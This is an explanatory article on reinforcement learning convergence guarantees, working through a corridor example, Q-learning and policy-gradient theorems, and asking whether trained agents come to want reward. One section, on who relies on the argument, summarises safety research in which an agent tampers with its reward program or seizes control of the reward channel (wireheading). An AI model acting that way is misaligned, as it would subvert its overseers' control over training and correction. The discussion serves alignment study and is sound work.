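# Convergence guarantees in reinforcement learning and the gap between optimal and trained policies

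## The argument that training converges to a reward maximizer

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, and AI companies use it to adjust large language models after they have learned to predict text. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have convergence guarantees, which are theorems that the program's behavior approaches the behavior that earns the most reward, provided that training meets certain conditions.

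Many people infer from these theorems that an AI system trained on reward will maximize reward, or even want it. The inference matters for safety because a system that wants reward has a reason to take control of the process that assigns it. Whether the inference holds for a particular system depends on how far its training departs from the theorems' assumptions.

### States, actions and return

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes learning in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as a loop between an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. In a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind most of the theorems, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend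 only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

This scheme treats the reward as external to the agent, even when the same physical body computes it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The agent may still know exactly how the reward works.

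An agent's aim in the formalism is a high return, the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is therefore worth γ^(k−1) times its face value.

For example, a robot carrying trash stands in a corridor. A bin is one step to its left, and dropping the trash there gives a reward of 1. A button is twenty steps to its right, and pressing it does nothing useful but gives a reward of 10. Either action ends the episode, every other step gives no reward, and γ is 0.9. Going to the bin has a return of 1. Going to the button has a return of 10 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.35, because the reward arrives on the twentieth step.

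A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may be random, giving each action a probability. A value function gives the expected return under a given policy, either from a state (written V) or from a state and a first action (written Q). The starting position has a value of 1 under the policy "always go left," which leads to the bin, and 1.35 under "always go right," which leads to the button. Going right is the optimal policy, π*, because no other policy has a higher expected return. A robot that always goes to the bin therefore has a suboptimality gap of 0.35. Which policy is optimal depends on the discount factor γ, which the designers chose. If γ is below about 0.886, the button's discounted reward is less than 1 and the optimal policy is to go to the bin.

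### Learning values and learning a policy directly

The optimal values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation. In an environment without chance, such as the corridor, it reads

V*(s) = max over actions of [ r + γV*(s′) ]

where r is the reward for the action and s′ the state it leads to. The value of a place is the value of the best move from it. At the robot's starting point the two candidates are 1 for the bin and 0.9 × 1.50 for a step toward the button, 1.50 being the optimal value one step to the right.

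Value-based training works toward values that satisfy this equation, then chooses the action with the highest value in each state. Value iteration, the simplest version, starts with a table of zeros and repeatedly replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the equation. In the corridor, the first sweep gives a value of 10 to the position next to the button. Each further sweep carries that value one position left and multiplies it by 0.9. For the first nineteen sweeps, the bin has the higher value at the starting position. On the twentieth, the button's value there becomes 1.35, and the policy switches to the button. Value iteration needs a full description of the corridor in advance, whereas other value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the same table from the robot's own steps.

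Policy-gradient training skips the table of optimal values and adjusts the policy itself, usually a neural network with parameters θ. REINFORCE, the basic method in this family, runs an episode, computes the return G, and changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

for each action a that the agent took in state s, where α sets the size of the change. In words, the update makes actions that came before a high return more probable in the states where the agent took them. Suppose that the robot starts out equally likely to go left or right, that two adjustable scores set those probabilities, and that α is 1. It happens to go left, reaches the bin and collects 1. The update raises the probability of going left from 50% to 73%, and a second trip to the bin raises it to 82%. The button's reward of 10 plays no part in either calculation, since the robot has not been there. PPO and GRPO,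 which developers use on language models, are elaborations of the same idea.

A value-based agent compares estimates of future reward each time it acts, whereas a policy-gradient network need not contain any such estimates, and the return affects it only through training updates. Some policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, also train a value estimate, but they use it to compute the updates, and the policy can act without it.

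### The argument in four links

Put in full, the inference from convergence theorems to reward-seeking AI has four links.

1. Someone has proved that the training algorithm converges to an optimal policy.
2. The training run in question meets the conditions of the proof.
3. The run went far enough that the trained agent is close to the limit.
4. An agent whose behavior is close to optimal is motivated by reward.

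The links need different kinds of evidence. The first requires a theorem that covers the algorithm. The second depends on facts about the run, such as which states the agent visited and how the developers set the step sizes. Checking the third requires measuring the agent's return and estimating the best return available. The fourth is about why the agent acts as it does, which no measurement of return in training can settle. In the corridor, a robot that walks the twenty steps to the button every time satisfies the first three links, but it may be heading for reward, for the button, or simply to the right.

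The word "close" in the third link is also ambiguous, because an agent can come close to the optimal return with a policy very unlike the optimal one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many for any computer to solve the Bellman equation exactly. TD-Gammon plays with exceptional skill, but it may choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, those that do not come up in games between experts. These bad choices would hardly affect predictions of its results against experts, but they matter a good deal if we call an agent near-optimal in order to predict what it will do in new situations.

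### Who relies on it

Writers seldom state all four steps of the argument. They more often go directly from the training objective to the trained agent's behavior, and convergence to an optimal policy is the natural way to connect the two.

The wording goes back to Sutton and Barto's textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal." After a few examples of reward design, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." The passage is practical advice to designers to reward what they want done, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Later, the chapter makes the much weaker claim that real agents seldom reach an optimal policy and have to settle for approximations. These passages describe a problem to solve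 and acknowledge that the solutions fall short, but they contain no theory of what drives a trained network.

Safety researchers have built more on the stronger reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, starts from an agent that seeks to maximize reward and derives an incentive to tamper with the computer program that calculates it. The argument is that people can see how such tampering would raise the reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximize reward could not find the same trick. This depends on the phrase "designed to maximize reward", which is true of the training algorithm by construction, but the conclusion requires it to be true of the trained agent.

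Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why an agent might prefer the reward signal to the task. Suppose that people send a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like, and the agent must work out what the reward was for. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. Nothing it has observed can refute this, because the states people like and the reward have always occurred together. An agent that acts on this conclusion will try to control the reward channel, which researchers call wireheading. This argument is more careful than one from definition, because it identifies an ambiguity in the training data. But it assumes an agent that already forms hypotheses about the source of its reward and uses them to plan. The four links are supposed to show whether ordinary training produces such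 an agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a recent case. It defines reinforcement learning as training an AI to maximize its expectation of discounted future rewards, and it expects the trained agent to keep trying to maximize them. Reward maximization is one of its two main routes to dangerous misalignment, along with imitation of humans. The paper also has a reply to objections to the third link. It grants that training almost always finds only approximate solutions, but adds that more resources bring better ones, since larger networks, more data and more computation have consistently improved AI systems for a decade. On this view, trained agents fall short of the optimum but are getting closer to it, so the optimum is a fair guide to future agents. This is a serious argument about capability, but it doesn't strengthen the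 fourth link, since a more capable agent may be one that pursues something else more effectively.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the whole inference in his online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner introduced the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent can meet it without any internal representation of reward. Winning every game of chess does not meet it, because in ordinary chess the win and the reward arrive together.

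Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning agents (those built on neural networks) will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake and as their main concern. Turner also claims that reward is not well described as a utility function (a ranking of how good outcomes are), because in training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

The essay's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reinforce it each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and distances, so the updates strengthen trash-seeking. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it should then seize the button, given that no thought about obtaining updates has ever led to an update.

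Turner accepts that if value iteration ran its course in the world, an agent would inevitably pursue any large enough reward, even crossing an ocean for a very rewarding drug. But a real agent does not try every action, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit." The essay also responds to a looser version of the argument, which drops the theorems and relies on selection alone. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it, so selecting for something does not in general yield an agent that pursues it. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward in training. For example, if the rewarded goal is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

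Several commenters on Turner's essay thought its claim was too strong. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, should favor the first approach over time. Steve Byrnes would have softened "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily." Richard Ngo agreed with the point but thought Turner had put it far too strongly, and he doubted that as many people in the field had made the mistake as Turner supposed. Turner was not persuaded that the mistake was less common, since he had finished a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory while still believing that agents optimize reward.

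In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means that the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. This substantial limit excludes agents that search through possible futures and score them by predicted reward, as well as value-based agents, which choose actions by comparing estimated returns. Even for value-based agents, the fourth link needs care. If someone disconnects the corridor's button after training has ended, a robot with a finished value table still walks twenty steps to it, because the table still holds 1.35 for that direction. When Turner wrote the essay, he had also not yet analyzed how pretraining a language model on text changes what reinforcement learning then strengthens.

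### Selecting for reward, getting it and wanting it

Much of this dispute arises because "the agent maximizes reward" can mean three different things. The first is that training selects for reward, meaning that the algorithm's updates favor behavior that scored well. The second is that the agent gets high reward, which describes its past performance. The third is that the agent wants reward, which is a claim about what its choices depend on, and it predicts behavior in cases where reward and the task favor different actions.

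None of the three implies another, and the corridor has a counterexample for each step. Policy-gradient training can select for reward at every update and still produce a robot that always goes to the bin, earning 1 when it could have earned 1.35. A robot that always goes right earns the maximum, but if it keeps going right after the reward has moved elsewhere, it was not pursuing reward. An agent could also want reward but be bad at getting it, for example because it wrongly believes that the bin gives a reward of 20.

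*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post on Turner's question, draws the same distinction between a target state, which an agent steers toward, and a success metric, which measures how well it did. Reward is a success metric during training. Once training stops, the agent no longer learns from the results of its actions, so whatever it steers toward must already be in the network. The distinction is less clear for an agent that keeps learning after release, because its reward still changes it while it acts.

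Anyone judging a particular agent can work through the four links with these checks:

- Compare the run with the conditions of the theorems for agents that store a separate value for every state (links 1 and 2).
- Find out what mathematicians have proved for policy-gradient training, if that is how the agent learned (link 1).
- Bound the return lost when a network approximates the values (link 3).
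- Estimate how much experience a near-optimal policy would take (link 3).
- Check whether training ever tried the rewarding behavior (link 2).
- Write down the objective that training really optimized, including any penalty terms (links 1 and 2).
- Find the best policy that the agent's architecture and memory can express (link 3).
- Measure the remaining distance from optimal play or performance (link 3).
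- Ask what near-optimal behavior reveals about motivation (link 4).
- Decide whether the idealized, fully trained agent is still a sound guide where a link has failed (links 2 and 3).

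## Check the conditions of the tabular theorems

The strongest convergence guarantees are for tabular methods, which store a separate number for every state or state-action pair. To use one of these guarantees as evidence about an agent, an evaluator has to identify the exact training algorithm, find a theorem for it, and check whether the training run met the theorem's conditions. Policy iteration and value iteration need a full description of the environment, but Q-learning does not.

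### Value iteration

Each sweep of value iteration updates every entry in the table using the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. If the environment involves chance, the estimate for an action averages over the possible next states. The convergence proof bounds the largest error in the table.

1. Suppose that every entry is within e of the optimal value.
2. The estimate for one action adds a reward, which is exact, to γ times the next state's entry, which is off by at most e. The estimate is therefore off by at most γe. Averaging over next states cannot make this worse, since an average of errors never exceeds the largest of them.
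3. The sweep keeps the highest estimate. If every number in a list shifts by at most γe, the highest number also shifts by at most γe.
4. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, so a sweep leaves them unchanged. The new table is therefore within γe of them.

After k sweeps, the error is at most γ^k times the starting error, whatever the table's initial values. Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction.

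*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), so the error after k sweeps is at most γ^k/(1−γ). By this bound, getting every value within 0.01 takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter, and it appears in nearly every rate in this field.

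A small error in the values can cause a larger loss in return. If the value table is off by ε, choosing the action that looks best in every state can lower the return by up to 2γε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01, that is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

In the corridor, value iteration compares two candidates at the robot's starting position in every sweep:

| Sweep | Go to the bin | Step toward the button |
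|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.35 |

The 0.81 is the value of stepping right and then returning to the bin, and it doesn't change until the button's value arrives on sweep 20. The general bound guarantees the right choice in the start state only after 31 sweeps, because the largest initial error is 10, beside the button, and the bound after k sweeps is 10 × 0.9^k.

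At γ = 0.85, value iteration converges just as reliably, but the button's discounted value from the start is only 0.46. The optimal policy now goes to the bin from the three leftmost positions and to the button from the other seventeen. The theorem guarantees convergence to a policy with the highest discounted return, which may not be the policy that collects the most total reward.

### Policy iteration

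Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes the exact value of every state under the current policy by solving a set of linear equations. Improvement then switches each state to the action with the highest r + γV(s′) under those values.

Policy improvement never makes a policy worse. The new policy is chosen so that following it for one step and then returning to the old one is at least as good, in every state, as following the old policy throughout. The same reasoning applies to each further step, so following the new policy forever is also at least as good. If no change of action improves the value of any state, the current values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so the policy is optimal.

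The procedure must end because each round before the last produces a strictly better policy, and there are only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state. The corridor has 20 positions and two actions, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such policies. Starting from "always go left," the first round changes only the position beside the button, because every other position still has a better neighbor on its left. Each later round changes one more position, and the starting position switches in round 20. Starting from "always go right," the first round finds nothing to change.

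Belomestny and colleagues report the same bound for policy iteration as for value iteration, γ^k/(1−γ) after k rounds. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that, for any fixed discount factor, the number of rounds needed to reach an exactly optimal policy grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ross and Youssef, 2024) bounds the number of rounds for undiscounted tasks in which every policy eventually ends the episode. This bound grows as episodes get longer and, more slowly, as the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks.

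### Q-learning and its six conditions

After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, a Q-learning agent updates one table entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′,b) ]

The step size α sets how much the new experience counts against the old estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that, for a discount factor below 1, every entry converges to its optimal value with probability 1 under these conditions:

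- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent stores a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
- The agent tries every pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.

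The step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. If they shrink too fast, the initial value permanently affects the estimate. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial value stays in the table forever. If the step sizes do not shrink, the estimate keeps fluctuating with each new random outcome. Step sizes of 1/n, where n counts the visits to the state-action pair, satisfy both requirements, since the sum of 1/n grows without limit and the sum of 1/n² is finite, at about 1.64.

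Watkins and Dayan proved the theorem with an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience: the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The deck is in order of time, with the initial table on the bottom card. To play action a in state s, a player goes down the deck to the latest card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps looking down the deck for an earlier card with the same state and action. The best achievable score in this game equals the value in Q-learning's table. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities converge to those of the real environment, so its optimal values converge to the real optimal values.

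Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a different proof, closer to the one for value iteration. A Q-learning update is a Bellman update plus random noise. Suppose that, from some time on, no entry is off by more than D. Each update then moves an entry toward a target that is, on average, within γD of its true value. The influence of the old error shrinks to zero because the step sizes add up to infinity, and the remaining noise shrinks to zero because their squares have a finite sum. So after some later time, no error exceeds a number slightly above γD, for instance 0.95D when γ is 0.9. Repeating the argument drives the bound to zero. Tsitsiklis mentions that Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh were developing a similar proof at the same time.

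Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on a related algorithm whose authors later withdrew a major result as entirely wrong. Zhang therefore wrote a proof of Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checked theorem is narrower than the one practitioners usually have in mind. A single fixed policy must choose the actions throughout training, and it must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other without falling into a rigid cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes the lower limit of 2/3 to the proof technique, and conventional proofs allow a wider range. The theorem does not cover agents that change how they explore as they learn, as most Q-learners do. Support for their convergence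 still comes from conventional proofs such as that of Tsitsiklis.

### Which conditions can give way

Tsitsiklis relaxed several of the conditions. Rewards may be unbounded as long as their variance is finite. The agent may use past experience to choose what to explore, which the proof by Watkins and Dayan implicitly ruled out. Parallel processors may work from outdated table entries, as long as they eventually discard them.

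The discount factor can equal 1 if every policy is certain to end the episode. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because a robot could pace back and forth forever. Tsitsiklis also covers some tasks of this kind, provided that wandering forever gives a total reward of negative infinity and the estimates stay bounded. Pacing in the corridor gives zero reward, but a reward of -0.01 per step would make the total negative infinity.

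Convergence does not always require finiteness either. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) proves that a variant of Q-learning for continuous states converges, assuming that the states and actions form a closed and bounded set and that the exploring agent's visits settle into a single stable distribution.

Two conditions are much harder to relax. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many trials of every state-action pair may be a strong requirement, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes are random. Any finite number of trials leaves some chance of a misleading sample. Separate table entries also matter, since Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, as a later section discusses.

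The condition on the environment is the easiest to overlook. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the agent must also observe the full state directly. The paper also criticizes the field's habit of treating learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution, and favors studying agents that keep adapting.

The shrinking step sizes that guarantee convergence in the theorems make an agent slow to respond when its environment changes. Suppose the robot in the corridor has pressed the button 10,000 times with step sizes of 1/n, and the designers then cut the button's reward from 10 to 5. The button is now worth 0.68 from the starting position, so the bin is better. But the table entry for pressing the button is the average of all past rewards, and it has to fall below 7.40 before the bin looks better to the robot. That takes about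 10,800 more presses.

### SARSA and fading exploration

Q-learning updates toward the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. SARSA, a close relative, updates toward the value of the action the agent takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's own behavior, including its random exploratory moves.

In the corridor, this can reverse the result. Suppose the robot moves left or right at random, with equal chance, on 10% of its steps and otherwise follows its best estimate. Heading for the button from the start is then worth about 1.11, still more than the bin. If 20% of its steps are random, the detours delay the reward enough that the button is worth only about 0.89, less than the bin. A SARSA robot that explores at this rate forever will learn to go to the bin, whereas Q-learning with the same exploration would learn the button's full value of 1.35.

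Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that SARSA converges to an optimal policy if, besides the table and step-size conditions, exploration meets two requirements. The agent must try each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must choose the action with the highest estimate. They call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration," or GLIE.

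One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the robot explores on one visit in 2,000 by the thousandth visit, yet the expected number of exploratory moves still grows without limit. A schedule of 0.5/n² would fade too fast, because the expected number of exploratory moves in that state would stay below one. For a constant exploration rate, Singh and colleagues prove the weaker result that learning converges to the best policy among those that keep exploring at that rate.

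### How long convergence takes

An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can still learn extremely slowly. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) showed that the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) when step sizes are 1/n, but grows only polynomially when they are 1/n^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1.

An example with one state shows the cause. Its only action leads back to the same state and gives no reward, so its true value is 0, and its table entry starts at 1. Each update with step size 1/n multiplies the entry by 1 − (1−γ)/n. At γ = 0.9, the entry after n updates is about 0.94/n^0.1, and it takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates to fall to 0.01, or about 1,600 years at a billion updates a second. The 1/n steps satisfy every condition of the convergence theorem, but the entry's target is 0.9 times its old value, so the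 steps shrink much faster than the error does. With step sizes of 1/(1+(1−γ)n), which also satisfy the conditions, the entry is 1/(1+0.1n) and falls to 0.01 after 990 updates.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how well Q-learning can do with good step sizes. If a simulator supplies a sample for every pair in each round, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is of the order

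(number of states × number of actions) / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. They also constructed an environment with four states and two actions in which Q-learning cannot do better. The best possible methods, which first estimate the environment's probabilities and then plan, need only (1−γ)³ in place of (1−γ)⁴, which is a hundredfold saving at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues trace Q-learning's disadvantage to overestimation. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and each update passes the excess on to other entries.

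### Applying the conditions to a training run

The evaluator needs a convergence theorem for the algorithm as the developers ran it, including its exploration and update schedule, because using a table does not guarantee convergence. Monte Carlo exploring starts is perhaps the simplest tabular method. It starts an episode from every state-action pair infinitely often, averages the returns that follow each pair, and always acts on the current averages. Sutton and Barto's textbook called its convergence one of the most fundamental open questions in the field. As Chen and colleagues recount, researchers later found an episodic environment with three states in which the method almost surely fails to converge. It does converge in environments where no optimal policy revisits a state, and modified versions converge in a wider range of environments.

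The best defense of the convergence argument is that its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A corridor robot with a constant step size of 1 violates the condition on squares, yet its table becomes exactly right after finitely many visits because nothing in the corridor is random. Singh and colleagues point out that purely greedy training, which lacks the required exploration, produced TD-Gammon and state-of-the-art elevator controllers. An agent that breaks a condition may therefore still be near-optimal, and the evaluator has to measure its performance to find out. Measurement is also needed when every condition holds, because the theorem describes unlimited training and the run may have stopped long before its values came close to the limit, as the 1/n example shows.

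The table below applies the conditions to three agents. The gridworld learner is a Q-learner on a small map. It stores its values in a table, shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate and never stops exploring at random. DQN, DeepMind's deep Q-network, learned to play Atari video games from screen images, with a neural network in place of the table. The language model writes answers to problems and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its state is the text so far and its action is the next token, or word fragment. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The number of states is therefore finite, but a training run could visit only a negligible fraction of them.

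| Condition | Gridworld Q-learner | DQN on Atari | Language model with outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states and actions | Met | Met, but the number of screens is astronomical | Met if answers have a length limit, but the number of texts is astronomical |
| Separate entry for each pair | Met | Broken: all states share one network | Broken: all texts share one network |
| Every pair tried infinitely often | Met in the limit | Broken | Broken |
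| Suitable step sizes | Met | Broken: constant step size | Broken: training stops after a limited number of updates |
| Bounded rewards | Met | Met: training clips rewards to between −1 and 1 | Met |
| Fixed Markov dynamics | Met | Partly met: the game is fixed, but a few frames may not show its full state | Met for a self-contained problem; often broken when users, tools or a changing grader are involved |
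| Algorithm covered by a tabular Q-learning theorem | Met | Broken | Broken: usually a policy-gradient method, which needs theorems of its own |

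## Check what is proved for policy-gradient training

Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods on language models, and the theorems for these methods are much more recent than those for Q-learning. As Mei, Dai and colleagues recount in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), researchers had long assumed no proof could guarantee that following the gradient of the expected return leads to the best policy. Some newer theorems guarantee this, but many assume exact gradients, which no real training run has. Other results show only that the gradient shrinks to zero, which is much weaker.

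### The softmax policy and its gradient

A softmax policy has a score θ(s,a) for each state and action, and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = e^θ(s,a) / (sum of e^θ(s,b) over all actions b)

A language model does this for every token it generates, using a neural network to compute the scores from the text so far. Most of the theorems below assume a separate score for each state-action pair, so they are tabular too.

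In the simplest case, called a bandit, there is one state and each episode lasts one action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, start from the slope of the expected reward for one action's score:

π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. With many states, the slope is also proportional to how often the policy visits the state, and the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), takes the place of r(a) − r̄. The slope for a good action can therefore be tiny because the policy rarely visits the state or rarely picks the action, however much the action would gain.

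The expected return is also not a concave function of the scores. A concave function never dips below a straight line between two points on its graph, so it is flat only at its maximum. With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, the expected reward equals the probability of the better action, which is an S-shaped function of the better action's score minus the other's. At differences of −4 and 0 the expected reward is 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. At the midpoint, −2, it is only 0.12, so the curve dips below the line. When the difference is very negative, the curve is almost flat even though the policy is close to the worst possible.

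### A vanishing gradient is not an optimum

For a function that isn't concave, the standard guarantee is that gradient ascent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call this the folklore guarantee for policy gradients. A corridor robot that always goes to the bin is at a stationary point, because its probability of stepping right is zero and this makes the gradient zero, but its suboptimality gap is still 0.35.

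Agarwal and colleagues give a more extreme example. The agent starts at one end of a chain of states, with the only reward at the other end. Suppose the policy stores its action probabilities directly and in every state chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time. With about 600 states and a matching discount factor, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, yet the return is at least 75 below optimal. Other algorithms can solve such chains with a reasonable amount of experience, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

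The starting states of episodes matter for the same reason. Mei and colleagues (2020) consider a set of separate bandits, one per state. If no episode starts in a state, the scores there never change, and the policy can stay wrong in that state permanently.

### What exact gradients guarantee

Softmax policy gradient converges to the optimum when the gradients are exact and the starting distribution gives every state some probability. Agarwal and colleagues proved this for rewards between 0 and 1 and step sizes up to (1−γ)³/8, which is 0.000125 at γ = 0.9.

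1. With steps this small, no state's value ever falls, so all the values approach a limit.
2. Suppose that in the limit some action is still better than what the policy does. The gradient goes to zero and training keeps visiting every state, so the probability of that action must go to zero.
3. This requires some score in that state to grow without bound. The hardest part of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot produce this combination.

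The theorem gives no rate. For a bandit with K actions, all equally likely at the start, the 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues proves that the gap after t steps is at most 5K²/t, for rewards between 0 and 1. It also proves that the gap eventually stays above a constant divided by t, so plain softmax policy gradient cannot converge faster than 1/t. With 100,000 actions, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, the upper bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after five trillion steps. In tasks with many states, the upper bound has a factor of 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state at any time in training.

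The two-action case shows how much the starting probability matters. Let p be the probability of the action worth 1, and use gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with infinitely many tiny steps. At a learning rate of 1, the difference between the scores grows at a rate of 2p(1−p), so p grows at a rate of 2p²(1−p)². The time to get from p₀ to p is half of F(p) − F(p₀), where

F(p) = 1/(1−p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1−p))

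| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 560 |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000 | about 500,000 |

Getting from 0.5 to 0.999 takes 506 units of time, about ten times as long as getting to 0.99, as the 1/t rate implies. Starting with a low probability slows training much more. If the better action starts at a probability of one in a million, it is still at five in a million after 400,000 units and below half a percent after 499,900. Anyone looking at the learning curve before then would conclude that training had converged on the worse action. The 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* also attributes slow convergence to states where the best action has a probability close to zero.

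Less extreme starting points can slow training too. The 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues also has an example with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it is close to optimal after 100 steps. If it starts with 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from that action.

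In tasks with many steps, convergence can be slow even when all actions start equally likely. In the corridor, for example, a robot that moves left or right at random in every position gets an average return of only 0.39 if its first step is to the right, compared with 1 for the bin. The exact gradient at the starting position therefore pushes the robot toward the bin. The gradient reverses only after the robot has learned to continue to the button from positions further right, and by then the probability of stepping right from the start is lower than when training began.

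Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built an environment that compounds this delay. It has a chain of key states, and the time that each one takes to converge is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. If an early state takes 10⁶ steps, later ones take 10⁹, then 3 × 10¹³, then more than 10²⁰. The number of steps needed to get within 0.07 of the optimum, averaged over states, is at least of the order

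(number of states)^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

where c is a constant, so it grows doubly exponentially with the effective horizon. This happens with exact gradients, at most three actions per state, and episodes that start in every state equally often. The environment is artificial and has an enormous number of states, so the result does not show that ordinary tasks are this slow. It does rule out any general promise that softmax policy gradient converges in a reasonable time.

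### What changes with sampled gradients

In practice, the agent estimates the gradient from the actions it takes. These estimates are correct on average, but in the two-action case, a REINFORCE learner that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the better action doesn't change its policy until it first tries that action, which takes an average of a million attempts.

Plain softmax policy gradient still converges to the best action in bandits. The 2021 paper by Mei and colleagues proved this for rewards without noise. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) covers noisy rewards and small constant learning rates, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to every constant learning rate if no two actions have the same average reward. The 2024 and 2025 proofs don't cover tasks with many states, and the 2025 theorem gives no convergence rate.

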